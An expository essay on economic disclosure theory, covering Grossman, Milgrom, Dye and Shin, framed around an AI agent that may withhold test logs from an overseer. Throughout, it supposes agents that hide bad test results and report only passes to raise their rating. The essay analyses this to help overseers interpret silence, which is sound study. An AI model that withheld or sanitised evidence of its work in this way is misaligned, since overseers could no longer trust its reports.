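# Uncertain possession of evidence: Dye's disclosure model and what AI models know but do not report

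## The unraveling argument and what it assumes

Disclosure theory is the branch of economics that studies what people reveal when they can prove what they know but may stay silent. In its models, a sender who may hold evidence decides whether to show it. A receiver sees whatever the sender discloses and estimates something that matters to the sender, such as the value of a company. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, give the examples of a seller who can show audited accounts to prospective buyers and a driver who can show an insurer her past record.

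These models assume hard evidence, which the sender can withhold but cannot fake. Whatever the receiver sees is therefore true, and the sender can mislead only by omission. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a new hedge fund that trades with its own money for a while before it opens to outside investors. The manager can show the recent returns and leave out the early ones, and investors who do not know when the trading began cannot tell how much is missing.

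The best-known result in the field is that, under certain conditions, this kind of omission does not benefit the sender. A receiver who knows that the sender has evidence will read silence as bad news, so almost every sender does better by disclosing it. Economists call this unraveling. But Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the result fails if the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any evidence.

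### A test log

The sender can also be an AI system. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text, using a very large body of writing. People or automatic checks then score its outputs, and further training adjusts the network to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The industry calls a language model an AI agent when it has tools that let it run commands and edit files.

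Suppose an AI agent has written a piece of software and may also have a test log that proves the software's quality, x. The receiver is the overseer, the person or system that checks the agent's work. Before she sees anything, the overseer regards every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Her rating of the software is the value of x she expects, given what she has seen. We assume the agent wants a high rating, which is a natural starting point for a system shaped by feedback. It can attach the log, in which case the rating is exactly x, or it can say nothing about the log.

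For now, let the agent have the log, and let the overseer know that it does.

If agents never attached their logs, the overseer would learn nothing from a missing log and would rate the software at 1/2, the average. An agent whose log proves a quality of 0.8 would then be rated 0.3 too low if it stayed silent. Every other agent above 1/2 would also be underrated, so all of them disclose. The agents that remain silent have qualities between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4, so the overseer should now rate software without a log at 1/4. Agents between 1/4 and 1/2 are then underrated, and they disclose too. The receiver's estimate after seeing no disclosure is called the silence value, and it halves with every round.

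| Round | Agents that disclose | Agents still silent | Silence value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | above 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | above 1/4 | 0 to 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | above 1/8 | 0 to 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 10 | above 1/1024 | 0 to 1/1024 | 1/2048 |

An agent with a mediocre log, say x = 0.3, discloses in the second round, while one with a very bad log, x = 0.01, stays silent until the seventh. Its rating is then very low, but slightly higher than it would get by staying silent. In the limit, only an agent with x = 0 has no reason to disclose, and it is indifferent because its rating is 0 either way.

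The process ends at the same point wherever it starts. Smith's lecture slides for a Stanford course, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, apply the same argument to students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. At first, only students above 3.8 show their grades. Those who stay silent then have an expected average of 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 shows their grades too. That lowers the expected average of the silent students to 2.45, and so on down.

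### Why no threshold survives

The rounds are a way of seeing the result. The proof is shorter and does without them.

Whatever the overseer makes of silence, she makes the same thing of it for every silent agent, because she cannot tell them apart. Disclosure, on the other hand, earns an agent its own x. So agents with x above the silence value disclose and agents below it do not, and any stable pattern of behavior must have a cut-off. Call it the disclosure threshold T: agents with x below T withhold the log. An agent exactly at T must be indifferent between the two options, which means that the silence value must equal T. The silence value is also the average quality of the agents that stay silent. A stable threshold therefore has to satisfy

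T = E[x | x < T],

where the right-hand side is the expected value of x given that x is below T. No positive T can do this. The right-hand side is an average of numbers that are all smaller than T, so it is smaller than T as well. With x uniform between 0 and 1 the average is T/2, and T = T/2 only at T = 0. The uniform distribution plays no special part, however. For any continuous distribution of quality, the average of what lies below a point falls short of that point, and the threshold has nowhere to rest except at the very bottom.

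When every agent discloses, the overseer never observes silence, so she cannot learn from experience what it would mean. If she treats it as a sign of x = 0, no agent gains by going silent, so full disclosure is stable.

Two papers from 1981 established the result in the form that economists now cite. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether the law needs to force sellers to disclose, or whether forbidding them to lie is enough. When many sellers compete, those with good products have an obvious reason to disclose. More surprisingly, Grossman claimed that even a monopolist with a poor product, selling to customers he will deal with only once, ends up disclosing everything.

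Grossman's example is a seller of boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100, and the seller may label it with any true statement, including a vague one such as "at least six apples". Buyers should conclude that a box with that label holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. The argument therefore applies to partial disclosure as well as silence. If the agent in the test-log example attaches only a page proving that x is at least 0.6, the overseer should rate the software at 0.6. Grossman stresses that buyers don't need a track record of the seller to draw these conclusions, because they can work out what each kind of seller would find profitable.

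Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and his commission rises with the quantity the buyer purchases. To exclude a degenerate outcome in which the buyer resolves to ignore everything the salesman says and the salesman, knowing this, says nothing useful, Milgrom required the buyer to act in her own interest on any report she receives, even one she did not expect. Under this requirement, the salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium, and the buyer's attitude is one of "extreme skepticism".

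His proof differs from the threshold argument and also covers partial reports. In terms of the test log, every agent could attach its whole log and receive x, so whatever it does instead must get it a rating of at least x. No rating is therefore below the true quality. But ratings are expectations, so their average across all agents must equal the average of x. If ratings are never too low and are right on average, they cannot be too high either, except in cases of zero probability. Every agent therefore receives exactly x, and the overseer learns everything she would have learned from the log.

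Grossman and Milgrom each cite the other's version of the argument. The name "unraveling" is a little older, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Viscusi on labor markets.

### The premises

Outside the models, people and firms keep quiet a great deal. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants have not usually shown their hygiene reports until regulators made them. The proof is sound, so in such cases at least one of its premises must be false. Authors differ on how to count them. Dranove and Jin list eight, several of them about markets, such as the absence of strategic rivalry between sellers. The test-log example satisfies those by construction, with one agent, one overseer and a single measure of quality whose distribution she knows. Five premises remain that bear on any sender and receiver:

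1. The evidence that the sender shows is verifiable.
2. The receiver knows that the sender has it.
3. The receiver draws the skeptical inference, that is, lowers her estimate because the sender was silent.
4. The sender knows what evidence it has and can report it.
5. The sender withholds evidence only to raise the receiver's estimate, and the receiver knows this.

The discussion below assumes premise 1, to separate the problem of silence from the problem of lies, and examines the other four premises in turn. This is a substantial assumption, because some claims can't be verified. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which any third party can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can. If agents could falsify their test logs, an agent with x = 0.2 could present a log that showed 0.9, and the overseer would learn little from logs and even less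 from their absence.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook because the early papers build it into their set-ups. Grossman's apple buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledges that the assumption is strong, since his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the number of the salesman's pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue it. Dye's model is the simplest case of that idea, with either one piece of evidence or none. In the test log example, the premise may fail simply because nobody ran the tests, which would leave even an agent with excellent software with nothing to attach.

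Premise 3 requires the receiver to repeat the reasoning until it reaches the lowest value. An overseer who stops after the first round values silence at 1/4, and every agent below 1/4 then prefers to stay silent. The sender must also expect the skepticism, or it will not disclose. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) provides some evidence on this second requirement from American streetcar companies in the 1890s. It uses these companies because no law made them publish their earnings and a trusted financial newspaper had just begun a quarterly supplement in which they could. About 75 percent of the companies disclosed in the first supplement, in March 1895, and close to 100 percent did in the eighth, in November 1896. The companies that held out longest were on average less profitable, and the relatively better companies among those still silent kept switching to disclosure.

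This pattern closely resembles the rounds in the table, spread over twenty months. Bourveau and colleagues explain it by assuming that companies differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned, and that they learned. A company that reasons one step ahead discloses if it is better than average. A company that reasons two steps ahead also discloses if it is better than the average of the below-average companies. Their statistical model fits the data better with this feature than without it, although they concede that other models of learning could make similar predictions. The case is encouraging for the unraveling argument, but the conditions were favorable, because investors could assume that a streetcar company knew its own earnings and the newspaper came back every quarter.

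A firm and a language model begin to differ at premise 4. Grossman concludes that the seller "discloses the truth when he knows it", and a seller of apples can be assumed to know it. A company can lose track of a document, but economists seldom give that possibility much weight. A language model may contain information that its answers do not reliably express, which researchers call latent knowledge. It is then unclear in what sense the model has the evidence. The test log is in a file, so the overseer could at least look for it. If the agent had only picked up signs of a fault while writing the code, there might be no file to find, and the agent might have nothing it could report when asked.

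Premise 5 is that the sender withholds evidence only because it would lower the receiver's estimate, which is called strategic withholding, and that the receiver can count on this. It also presupposes that every sender wants to push the estimate in the same direction. Ali and colleagues single out this condition in the work of Grossman and Milgrom, and show its importance with the example of a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a good. If she proves that it is worth $80 to her, the monopolist charges $80 and she gains nothing from the purchase. She therefore has no reason to set herself apart from other buyers, silence does not count against her in the same way, and the outcome can be anything from full disclosure to none.

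A cost of disclosure breaks the premise even when the sender wants a high estimate. Smith's slides work through the standard model, from papers by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose attaching the log costs the agent c, in the same units as the rating. An agent at the threshold T is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so T − c equals the rating for silence. With x uniform, that rating is T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1, agents with qualities below 0.2 stay silent and the overseer rates silence at 0.1. If c is 1/2 or more, not even the best agent discloses. When c is small, silence still lowers the overseer's estimate, but not to the lowest possible quality. An overseer who did not know about the cost would rate silent agents too low.

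The premise can also fail in the other direction. Smith notes that company managers often volunteer bad news, more often than models of this kind can explain, and suggests that they may be protecting a reputation for candor or guarding against lawsuits. A manager may also not care about the share price at all. The overseer of an AI agent faces a harder version of this problem, because she must guess the motives of a system that may leave something out for reasons unrelated to its rating.

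## Dye's model: the receiver does not know whether evidence exists

So far, the overseer has known that the agent has a test log. If she does not know this, she cannot tell whether an agent that attaches no log has a bad one or none at all.

Investors face the same problem with company managers, and Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used it to explain why managers withhold information that isn't proprietary. Information is proprietary if disclosing it could change what the firm later earns, for instance by helping a competitor, so managers have an obvious reason to keep it secret. But people commonly believe that managers also hold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings themselves. By the unraveling argument, managers should release this information, but often they don't. Dye offered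 two theories of why, and later work took up the one in which investors are unsure whether the manager has the information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this theory further, and economists usually cite the two papers together.

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives the example of a doctoral student who sends a paper to a journal before she applies for academic jobs. She tells employers if the journal asks for a revision and keeps quiet if it rejects the paper. When she keeps quiet, employers cannot tell whether her paper was rejected, she never submitted one, or she is still waiting for an answer.

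### Where the threshold settles

In Dye's model, the sender has no evidence with probability p. The receiver knows p but does not know whether this sender has evidence. The result depends on a sender without evidence being unable to prove that it has none. If an agent without a log could prove that there was no log, it would do so and get the average rating. Any agent that stayed silent would then have a log, and the unraveling argument would apply as before. An unsupported statement such as "I ran no tests" doesn't help, because an agent with a terrible log can write the same sentence.

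Any positive p rules out full disclosure. If every agent with a log attached it, a missing log would mean that no log existed, and the overseer would rate the software at the prior mean μ, which is 1/2 in the example. An agent whose log proves a value of 0.3 would then do better by withholding it. Universal silence is not stable either, because agents with above-average logs would disclose them. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter use the same two contradictions in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, for a variant where managers can reveal how risky their firms are. The managers reveal low risk and withhold high risk.

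The threshold T therefore lies somewhere in between. To find it, write F(T) for the probability that x is below T. The silent senders include those without evidence, who make up a share p of all senders and have average quality μ. They also include those who have evidence and withhold it, who make up a share (1 − p)F(T) and have average quality E[x | x < T]. The silence value is the average over both groups, weighted by their sizes:

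silence value = [pμ + (1 − p)F(T)E[x | x < T]] / [p + (1 − p)F(T)].

As in the unraveling proof, a sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so the silence value must equal T. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

p(μ − T) = (1 − p)F(T)(T − E[x | x < T]).

The left-hand side is the total amount by which the receiver underrates senders without evidence, and the right-hand side is the total by which she overrates senders who withhold it. The two are equal because she is right on average about silent senders. Any rating that an agent gains by hiding a bad log is therefore lost by agents that had nothing to show.

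Integration by parts turns the right-hand side into something easier to work with:

p(μ − T) = (1 − p) ∫ F(x) dx,

where the integral runs from the bottom of the range up to T. As T rises from the bottom of the range towards μ, the left-hand side falls steadily to zero, while the right-hand side starts at zero and grows. They cross exactly once, so there is one threshold and it lies below μ. A sender whose evidence is better than average therefore always discloses it. If p rises, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks at any given T, which moves the crossing point up. The likelier it is that a sender has nothing to show, the more bad evidence other senders can hide.

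Smith also proves that the threshold is unique, using almost no algebra. Suppose two thresholds were possible. No sender would do worse under the one with the higher silence value, and the silent senders would do strictly better, so the receiver's average estimate would be higher. But that average must equal μ under either threshold, which is a contradiction.

### A doubt of one percent

In the test-log example μ is 1/2 and the integral is T²/2, so the condition becomes p(1 − 2T) = (1 − p)T². Adding pT² to both sides turns this into p(1 − T)² = T², and taking square roots gives

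T = √p / (1 + √p).

A proportion p + (1 − p)T of all agents stay silent, which simplifies to √p. Agents without a log are a proportion p of all agents, so they make up p/√p = √p of the silent ones. The other 1 − √p of the silent agents have a log and strategically withhold it.

| Probability p that there is no log | Threshold T, also the silence value | Agents that are silent | Silences that are strategic |
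|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

Because of the square root, small doubts have large effects. When p is 0.01, only one agent in a hundred has no log, yet the worst 9 percent of those that have one withhold it. If p were 0.0001, 1 percent of agents would still be silent, and nearly all of them would be withholding a log.

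The overseer is less skeptical of silence than in the unraveling case, but she is still skeptical. When 1 percent of agents have no log, nine out of ten silent agents are hiding one, and she should rate a silent agent's software at 0.09, compared with an average of 0.5 for all agents. Even when half of all agents have no log, silence lowers her estimate to 0.41. This hurts the agents without logs. Their software also has an average quality of 0.5, and some of it is excellent, but she rates all of it at T. They lose most when they are rare, an average of 0.41 each at p = 0.01 against 0.09 at p = 0.5.

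Later rounds of reasoning also matter less here than in the unraveling argument. Take p = 0.25 and suppose again that at first no agent discloses. The value of silence starts at 0.5, drops to 0.35 after the agents above 0.5 disclose, and reaches 0.3335 after the next round, close to its limit of 1/3. An overseer who thinks only one step ahead is therefore nearly right. In the unraveling case, she would have valued silence at 1/4 when the correct value was 0. Doubt about whether evidence exists makes the result depend less on premise 3, that the receiver carries the skeptical inference all the way through.

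A mistake about p can do more damage. Suppose a quarter of agents have no log, but the overseer believes that only 1 percent do. She rates silent agents at 0.09, and every agent with a log above 0.09 attaches it. Most silent agents then have no log, and the true average quality of the silent group is 0.40. If she instead believes that half of all agents have no log, she rates silent agents at 0.41 when their true average is 0.34. In this example, at least, overestimating how often evidence exists is much worse than underestimating it.

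The figure of 9 percent depends on quality being continuous. Smith sets an exercise in which the evidence can take only three values. Applied to the test log, this could mean a quality of 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For any positive p, every agent whose log shows 0 then withholds it. With p = 0.01, about a quarter of all agents do so, and withholding accounts for 96 percent of silences. These agents gain little, since the silence value is only 0.02, but the overseer sees far fewer logs. Such coarse evidence is common, as many software tests report only a pass or a fail.

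How widely quality varies doesn't affect how often agents disclose. If quality were uniform between 0.25 and 0.75 and p were 0.25, the threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.42, but the worst third of the agents with logs would still withhold them. Smith proves the same for the normal distribution, where neither the mean nor the variance affects the probability of disclosure. If the market already knows which firms are more profitable, the model gives no reason to expect those firms to disclose more often, though Smith points out that researchers sometimes expect this.

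News from another source can expose a sender that has been withholding evidence. Suppose p is 0.25, an agent has stayed silent, and a user then reports a fault that rules out any quality above 1/2. Quality is now uniform between 0 and 1/2, so the threshold halves from 1/3 to 1/6. An agent whose log proves a quality of 0.25 was better off silent before the report but is better off attaching the log after it. If it attaches the log, the overseer learns that it probably had the log all along. Jung and Kwon drew this conclusion about managers who respond to bad news by showing that things are less bad than investors feared.

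### The minimum principle

In 2011 Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer described Dye's equilibrium in another way. For each policy on what to withhold, one can calculate the silence value that would be correct if senders followed it. The equilibrium policy is the one that gives the lowest value. The table shows the calculation for p = 0.25.

| Agents with logs withhold them if x is below | Correct silence value |
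|---|---|
| 0 (all disclose) | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 (none disclose) | 0.50 |

Adding a sender to the silent group lowers the group's average quality if the sender's quality is below that average, and raises it if the quality is above. So when the silent group's average is as low as possible, the senders with evidence who stay silent are exactly those whose quality is below that average. This is the same group that stays silent in Dye's equilibrium. The argument covers every disclosure policy, including those in which senders hide good evidence or decide at random.

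Although agents want high ratings, they end up with the lowest possible rating for silence because each takes that rating as given and chooses what is best for itself. Agents with good logs disclose them to avoid the silent group's low average, which lowers that average further, while agents with bad logs stay silent.

DeMarzo and colleagues see the principle as a broad generalization of the unraveling result, because in both cases the receiver interprets silence in the worst possible way. If she knows that the sender has evidence, the worst interpretation is the bottom of the range, but if she does not know, it is T, because the silent group always includes senders without evidence, whose average quality is μ. So if an overseer knows p, and agents without logs are of average quality, no pattern of withholding could justify a rating below T.

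*Disclosing a Random Walk* (2024) credits the principle to both Cheynel (2009) and Acharya and his co-authors, and extends it to two periods under the name "suspicious belief principle".

### A known cost instead of an unknown log

The standard alternative to Dye's explanation is that disclosure has a known cost, c. In the models of Jovanovic and Verrecchia, which take this approach, the receiver is sure that the evidence exists, and the disclosure threshold T satisfies T − c = E[x | x < T]. In the test-log example, this gave T = 2c.

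Both explanations predict that senders disclose good evidence and withhold bad evidence, and with suitable numbers they put the threshold in the same place. They still differ about what silence means. With a doubt of p = 1/4 or a known cost of c = 1/6, agents withhold any log that proves less than 1/3, and the rest of the comparison looks like this:

| | Doubt about the log, p = 1/4 | Known cost, c = 1/6 |
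|---|---|---|
| Agents that are silent | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Silences that are strategic | 1/2 | all |
| Silence value | 1/3 | 1/6 |

An overseer who knew only that agents withhold logs below 1/3 would not know whether to rate silent agents at 1/3 or at 1/6. The rating should be 1/3 if some of them are silent because they have no log, since those agents raise the average. It should be 1/6 if disclosure is costly, because every silent agent then has a log that proves less than 1/3.

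Two differences distinguish Dye's model from one with a fixed disclosure cost. First, a sender with above-average evidence always discloses it in Dye's model, but a high enough cost can keep such a sender silent. If attaching the log costs 0.4, agents with a quality of 0.7 stay silent. Second, a wider spread of quality leads to more disclosure when there is a fixed cost, but does not change how often senders disclose in the uniform and normal versions of Dye's model. If quality ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, a cost of 1/6 would silence a sixth of agents instead of a third, because the cost would be smaller relative to what a typical agent could gain.

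Unlike Dye's model, the cost model can also have several equilibria with different disclosure thresholds, and firms prefer the ones with less disclosure. Investors are right on average in every equilibrium, so disclosure cannot raise the average share price, and firms lose the money they spend on it. Smith notes that a firm would rather commit to never disclosing.

Which model fits depends on whether the receiver can be sure that the evidence exists. Smith suggests the cost model for American companies that black out parts of contracts they have to file with the securities regulator, because the companies plainly know what the contracts contain. He thinks Dye's model fits drug companies better, because outsiders do not know when a firm receives the result of a clinical trial, and a firm with a secure monopoly has little to fear from competitors if it publishes. He is less sure about forecasts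 of annual earnings, Dye's own example, and asks how a firm could have no worthwhile information about its earnings.

### One model for both

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, argue that the two explanations are special cases of one theory. In their model every sender has evidence and a cost of disclosing it, but the cost varies from sender to sender and the receiver does not observe it. A sender discloses if x − c is at least as high as the silence value. Writing S for the silence value, the equilibrium condition is

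S = E[x | x < S + c],

where both x and c are now random. If c is the same for every sender, this is the known-cost model. If c is zero with probability 1 − p and infinite with probability p, it is Dye's. A sender without evidence behaves exactly like one that would have to pay an infinite price to show it, and the receiver cannot tell the difference. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter had made a similar observation about the cost of acquiring information.

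This covers many cases between the two extremes. The cost can be negative for senders that benefit from disclosure in some other way, and it can depend on x. That dependence matters for the test log, because the simplest form of Dye's model assumes that whether a log exists is independent of the software's quality. If careless agents both write worse code and skip the tests, then agents without logs write worse code than average, and the overseer should treat silence more harshly than the tables above suggest.

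Bertomeu and colleagues also claim that full disclosure can survive even when disclosure is costly. If the lowest possible value is zero, their condition for a full-disclosure equilibrium is that the cost never exceeds the value the sender would reveal. A fixed cost of 0.1 violates this condition in the test-log example, because an agent with x = 0.05 would end up with a negative payoff. If the cost is instead a quarter of x, perhaps because better work gives away more to competitors, disclosure leaves an agent with three quarters of x. When the rounds start at a silence value of 1/2, agents above 2/3 disclose, which lowers the silence value to 1/3. Agents above 4/9 disclose next, which lowers it to 2/9. The silence value shrinks by a third in each round instead of by half, but it still goes to zero, and every agent discloses.

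The claim becomes weaker at higher costs. Suppose the cost is three quarters of x. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, since an agent that expects a rating of 0 for silence will disclose and keep a quarter of x. But there is now another equilibrium, which every agent prefers, in which nobody discloses and the overseer rates everyone at 1/2. Bertomeu and colleagues apply a test that favors this second equilibrium. Suppose silent senders could propose that the receiver interpret their silence as she would in the other equilibrium. Exactly those senders who gain from the proposal would make it, and her estimate is correct if she accepts. Full disclosure never passes this test when an equilibrium with some silence also exists. The equilibrium with the highest silence value passes.

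Bertomeu and colleagues call this result a "maximum" principle. Despite its name, it is compatible with the minimum principle, because the two results compare different sets of policies. Acharya and his co-authors compared all the policies senders might follow when disclosure is free, and found that the equilibrium has the lowest silence value. Bertomeu and colleagues compared only equilibria. Dye's model has just one equilibrium, so there are no others to compare it with.

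Full disclosure can also survive a fixed cost if very bad outcomes are common enough. One example is the Laplace distribution, which has no lowest value and a fairly thick lower tail. Below its center, the average of everything under a given point is always 1 less than that point. A sender at the threshold therefore gains 1 in rating by separating itself from worse senders, so it will disclose if the cost is less than 1. This holds at every threshold below the center, however low, so the unraveling never stops. With a uniform distribution, the gain from disclosure at threshold T is T/2, which eventually drops below any fixed cost as T falls. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds in another model that full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the cost is positive but low enough.

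Bertomeu and colleagues conclude that disclosure costs do not necessarily imply withholding. This is correct in theory but has limited relevance to the test log, where quality has a lowest possible value. Agents close to that value have little to gain from disclosure, so a fixed cost will always lead some of them to withhold.

They make one further argument, which also applies to Dye's model, though they doubt that senders would settle on the arrangement it describes. In this argument, senders can spend money publicly without proving anything. In the test-log example, an agent without a log could burn resources worth 1/2, and the overseer could rate any agent that did so at 1/2 and any other silent agent at 0. An agent with a bad log would not imitate this, because it would be left with nothing, while disclosing its log would earn it x. Strategic withholding disappears because every agent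 with a log discloses it. But the agents without logs also end up with nothing, whereas in Dye's equilibrium they would have had T.

Data on company forecasts support the case for random costs. Dye's model and the known-cost model both predict that no sender discloses below a certain threshold. But in 19,060 yearly observations of American firms, many managers published forecasts that were worse than analysts expected, and many others kept quiet about results that were slightly better. Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that the disclosure cost has an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 4.0, in units of the standard deviation of earnings surprises. They assume the cost is normally distributed, so those figures imply that it was negative about a third of the time, meaning that the manager had some reason to disclose apart from the share price.

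The estimates depend on the assumption that costs are unrelated to earnings. Without it, the same data are consistent with a range of answers. "Cost" here means anything that makes a manager more or less inclined to disclose. The estimates use a normal distribution of costs, which rules out the infinite cost that would represent having no forecast, so they cannot show how often a manager was silent for that reason.

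## Several pieces of evidence, and senders who choose whether to look

So far the agent has had one test log or none. A real software project may have hundreds of tests, and an overseer who sees thirty passes does not know how many other tests the agent ran. She is unsure how much evidence the agent has and whether it looked for more.

### Showing the passes and hiding the failures

Shin (1994), in *News Management and the Value of Firms*, observed that informed parties often manage the release of news rather than lie. In *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003), he presented a simple model of this in which a firm runs several projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. The manager learns the outcome of each project early with probability θ, independently of the others. He can show investors any of the outcomes he has learned.

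In the software example, suppose there are ten tests. Each test passes with probability 1/2, and the agent holds each result with probability θ. The overseer's rating is now the number of tests she expects to have passed. With a single test, this is Dye's model with p = 1 − θ.

As before, full disclosure fails because the overseer would count a missing test as half a pass, so an agent with a failed test would gain half a point by leaving it out. *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) calls the natural equilibrium the "sanitization strategy", in which the sender reports every success and no failures.

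The probability that a missing test is a pass depends on θ. Of a hundred tests, fifty pass on average. If θ is 0.8, the agent holds and reports forty of those. The sixty tests missing from the report are the fifty failures and the ten passes that the agent never saw, so a missing test is a pass with probability 10/60, or 1/6. If θ is 0.5, the agent reports only 25 passes, and 25 of the 75 missing tests are passes, so the probability is 1/3. In general, the probability is (r − θr)/(1 − θr).

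| Passes reported out of 10 | Expected passes, θ = 0.8 | Expected passes, θ = 0.5 | Expected passes if nothing is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 8 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9 |

An overseer who takes the report at face value would use the last column and always rate the agent too high. In Dye's model she has to be skeptical only of silence, because a disclosed log leaves no doubt. Here she has to discount disclosures as well. *Modeling skepticism* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, emphasizes this difference. The discount is larger for agents that probably know more. At θ = 0.8 the agent is hiding 40 of the 60 missing results, compared with 25 of 75 at θ = 0.5.

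A poor report also leaves more doubt than a good one. If an agent runs ten tests and reports eight passes, two results remain unknown, but if it reports none, all ten do. This fits Shin's prediction that share returns vary more after a poor disclosure than after a good one.

Shin later let investors be unsure of θ. A sender who reports little good news then seems less informed, so investors are less suspicious of the gaps in the report. Suppose the overseer thinks that θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5. If the agent reports one pass out of ten tests, she puts the chance that θ is 0.8 at only 18 percent, because a well-informed agent would usually have found more passes to report. She then puts the chance that an unreported test passed at about 30 percent. If the agent reports six passes, the chance that θ is 0.8 is 87 percent, and the chance that an unreported test passed is about 19 percent.

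Whether the sanitization strategy holds up as an equilibrium depends on how the overseer would react if an agent unexpectedly admitted a failure. Suppose there are only two tests, θ is 0.8, and the agent has only one result, a failure. If it says nothing, the overseer expects 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 of a pass. If it reports the failure and she assumes that the other test gave no result, she expects half a pass. The agent then does better by admitting the failure, and the equilibrium breaks down. It survives only if she still suspects that the agent is hiding the other test's result.

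Shin acknowledges that more complex equilibria exist and that beliefs in such games are hard to determine. *Ralph's Binomial Sanitization* (2017), a teaching note based on Shin's model, prices an unexpectedly disclosed failure at face value. But the manager in its example learns each outcome with probability only 1/3, so silence is less suspicious and the manager still benefits from hiding the failure.

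### Records of unknown length

Jiang uses a rule for unexpected reports that Hart, Kremer and Perry proposed in 2017. The receiver takes such reports at face value, and the sender discloses everything whenever it loses nothing by doing so. Economists call an equilibrium that satisfies both conditions truth-leaning.

In the example with two tests and θ = 0.8, 4 percent of agents hold no results, 16 percent hold a single failure and 16 percent hold two failures. The rest have at least one pass to report. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, agents with a single failure report it. Half of the agents with two failures report one of them and the other half report nothing. The overseer expects 1/3 of a pass whether an agent reports one failure or nothing. The reports look more candid than under the sanitization strategy, but these ratings are the same as the one she gave silence there. The overseer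 would be wrong to give an agent credit for admitting a failure, since the agent may be hiding a second one.

With ten tests, the overseer can count the gaps, but the hedge fund investors described earlier can't, because the manager may have a longer record than the one shown. Some suspicion therefore always remains, however long the record is. Jiang shows that the theory still gives a definite answer when the amount of evidence has no limit. Every truth-leaning equilibrium gives the manager the same payoff for the same record, and one can calculate that payoff step by step.

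In Jiang's model each week is either high or low, and at face value only the number of high weeks minus the number of low weeks matters. Suppose the manager's record, from oldest to newest, is low, high, low, high, high. This difference is two for both the last two weeks and the last four. In equilibrium he shows at least the last four, even though one of them is low. Investors trust the two-week record less because a manager who has traded for only three weeks, the first of them low, could also show two high weeks but could not show those four.

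The timing of a disclosure can matter too. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) extends Dye's model to two signals and two dates. If a manager ends up disclosing only one signal, investors value the firm at least as highly when he disclosed it late as when he disclosed it early, even though an early discloser seems less likely to be hiding something. After a late disclosure, investors can rule out some middling values of the other signal, because a manager who had known them at the first date would have shown them then. Those values are below the average of what investors still consider possible, so ruling them out raises the average.

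### Whether better-informed senders reveal more

The examples so far leave it unclear whether the overseer should want agents to know more, because a better-informed agent has more to report but also more to hide. Lichtig and Weksler (2023) find in *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games* that the receiver is never worse off in equilibrium when the sender's evidence becomes more accurate. This is not true of all communication. For instance, when senders can say anything without penalty, having coarser information sometimes makes them more willing to share it.

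"More accurate" is used here in the statistician David Blackwell's sense. One test is more accurate than another if adding random noise to its results would reproduce the results of the other. The finding also requires that the sender always wants a higher rating, the receiver wants the rating to be close to the truth, disclosure is free, and the equilibrium is truth-leaning. The sender may hold any number of pieces of evidence, but the probability of holding each combination must stay the same as the evidence becomes more accurate.

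The proof is indirect, because equilibria with many pieces of evidence are hard to calculate. Suppose the overseer could commit in advance to a rating for each report. If agents switched to a more accurate test, she could add noise to their results and use her old ratings, which would leave her no worse off. She would do better still by replacing each random rating with its average, and Lichtig and Weksler check that agents would still report everything under this scheme. They then use a theorem by Hart, Kremer and Perry, which shows that a receiver in such games does as well in equilibrium as she could by committing.

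More evidence, as opposed to more accurate evidence, can make the receiver worse off. In an example from Lichtig and Weksler, the true value is 0, 6 or 7 with equal probability. These values could represent the quality of software, where all software obtains a certificate and software of quality 0 or 7 also comes with proof of its exact quality. Agents with a 7 show the proof, but agents with a 0 hide it and show only the certificate, so the overseer rates software with only the certificate at 3, the average of 0 and 6. She could tell all three qualities apart if software of quality 0 did not obtain the certificate, so the additional evidence only helps the worst agents pass for better ones.

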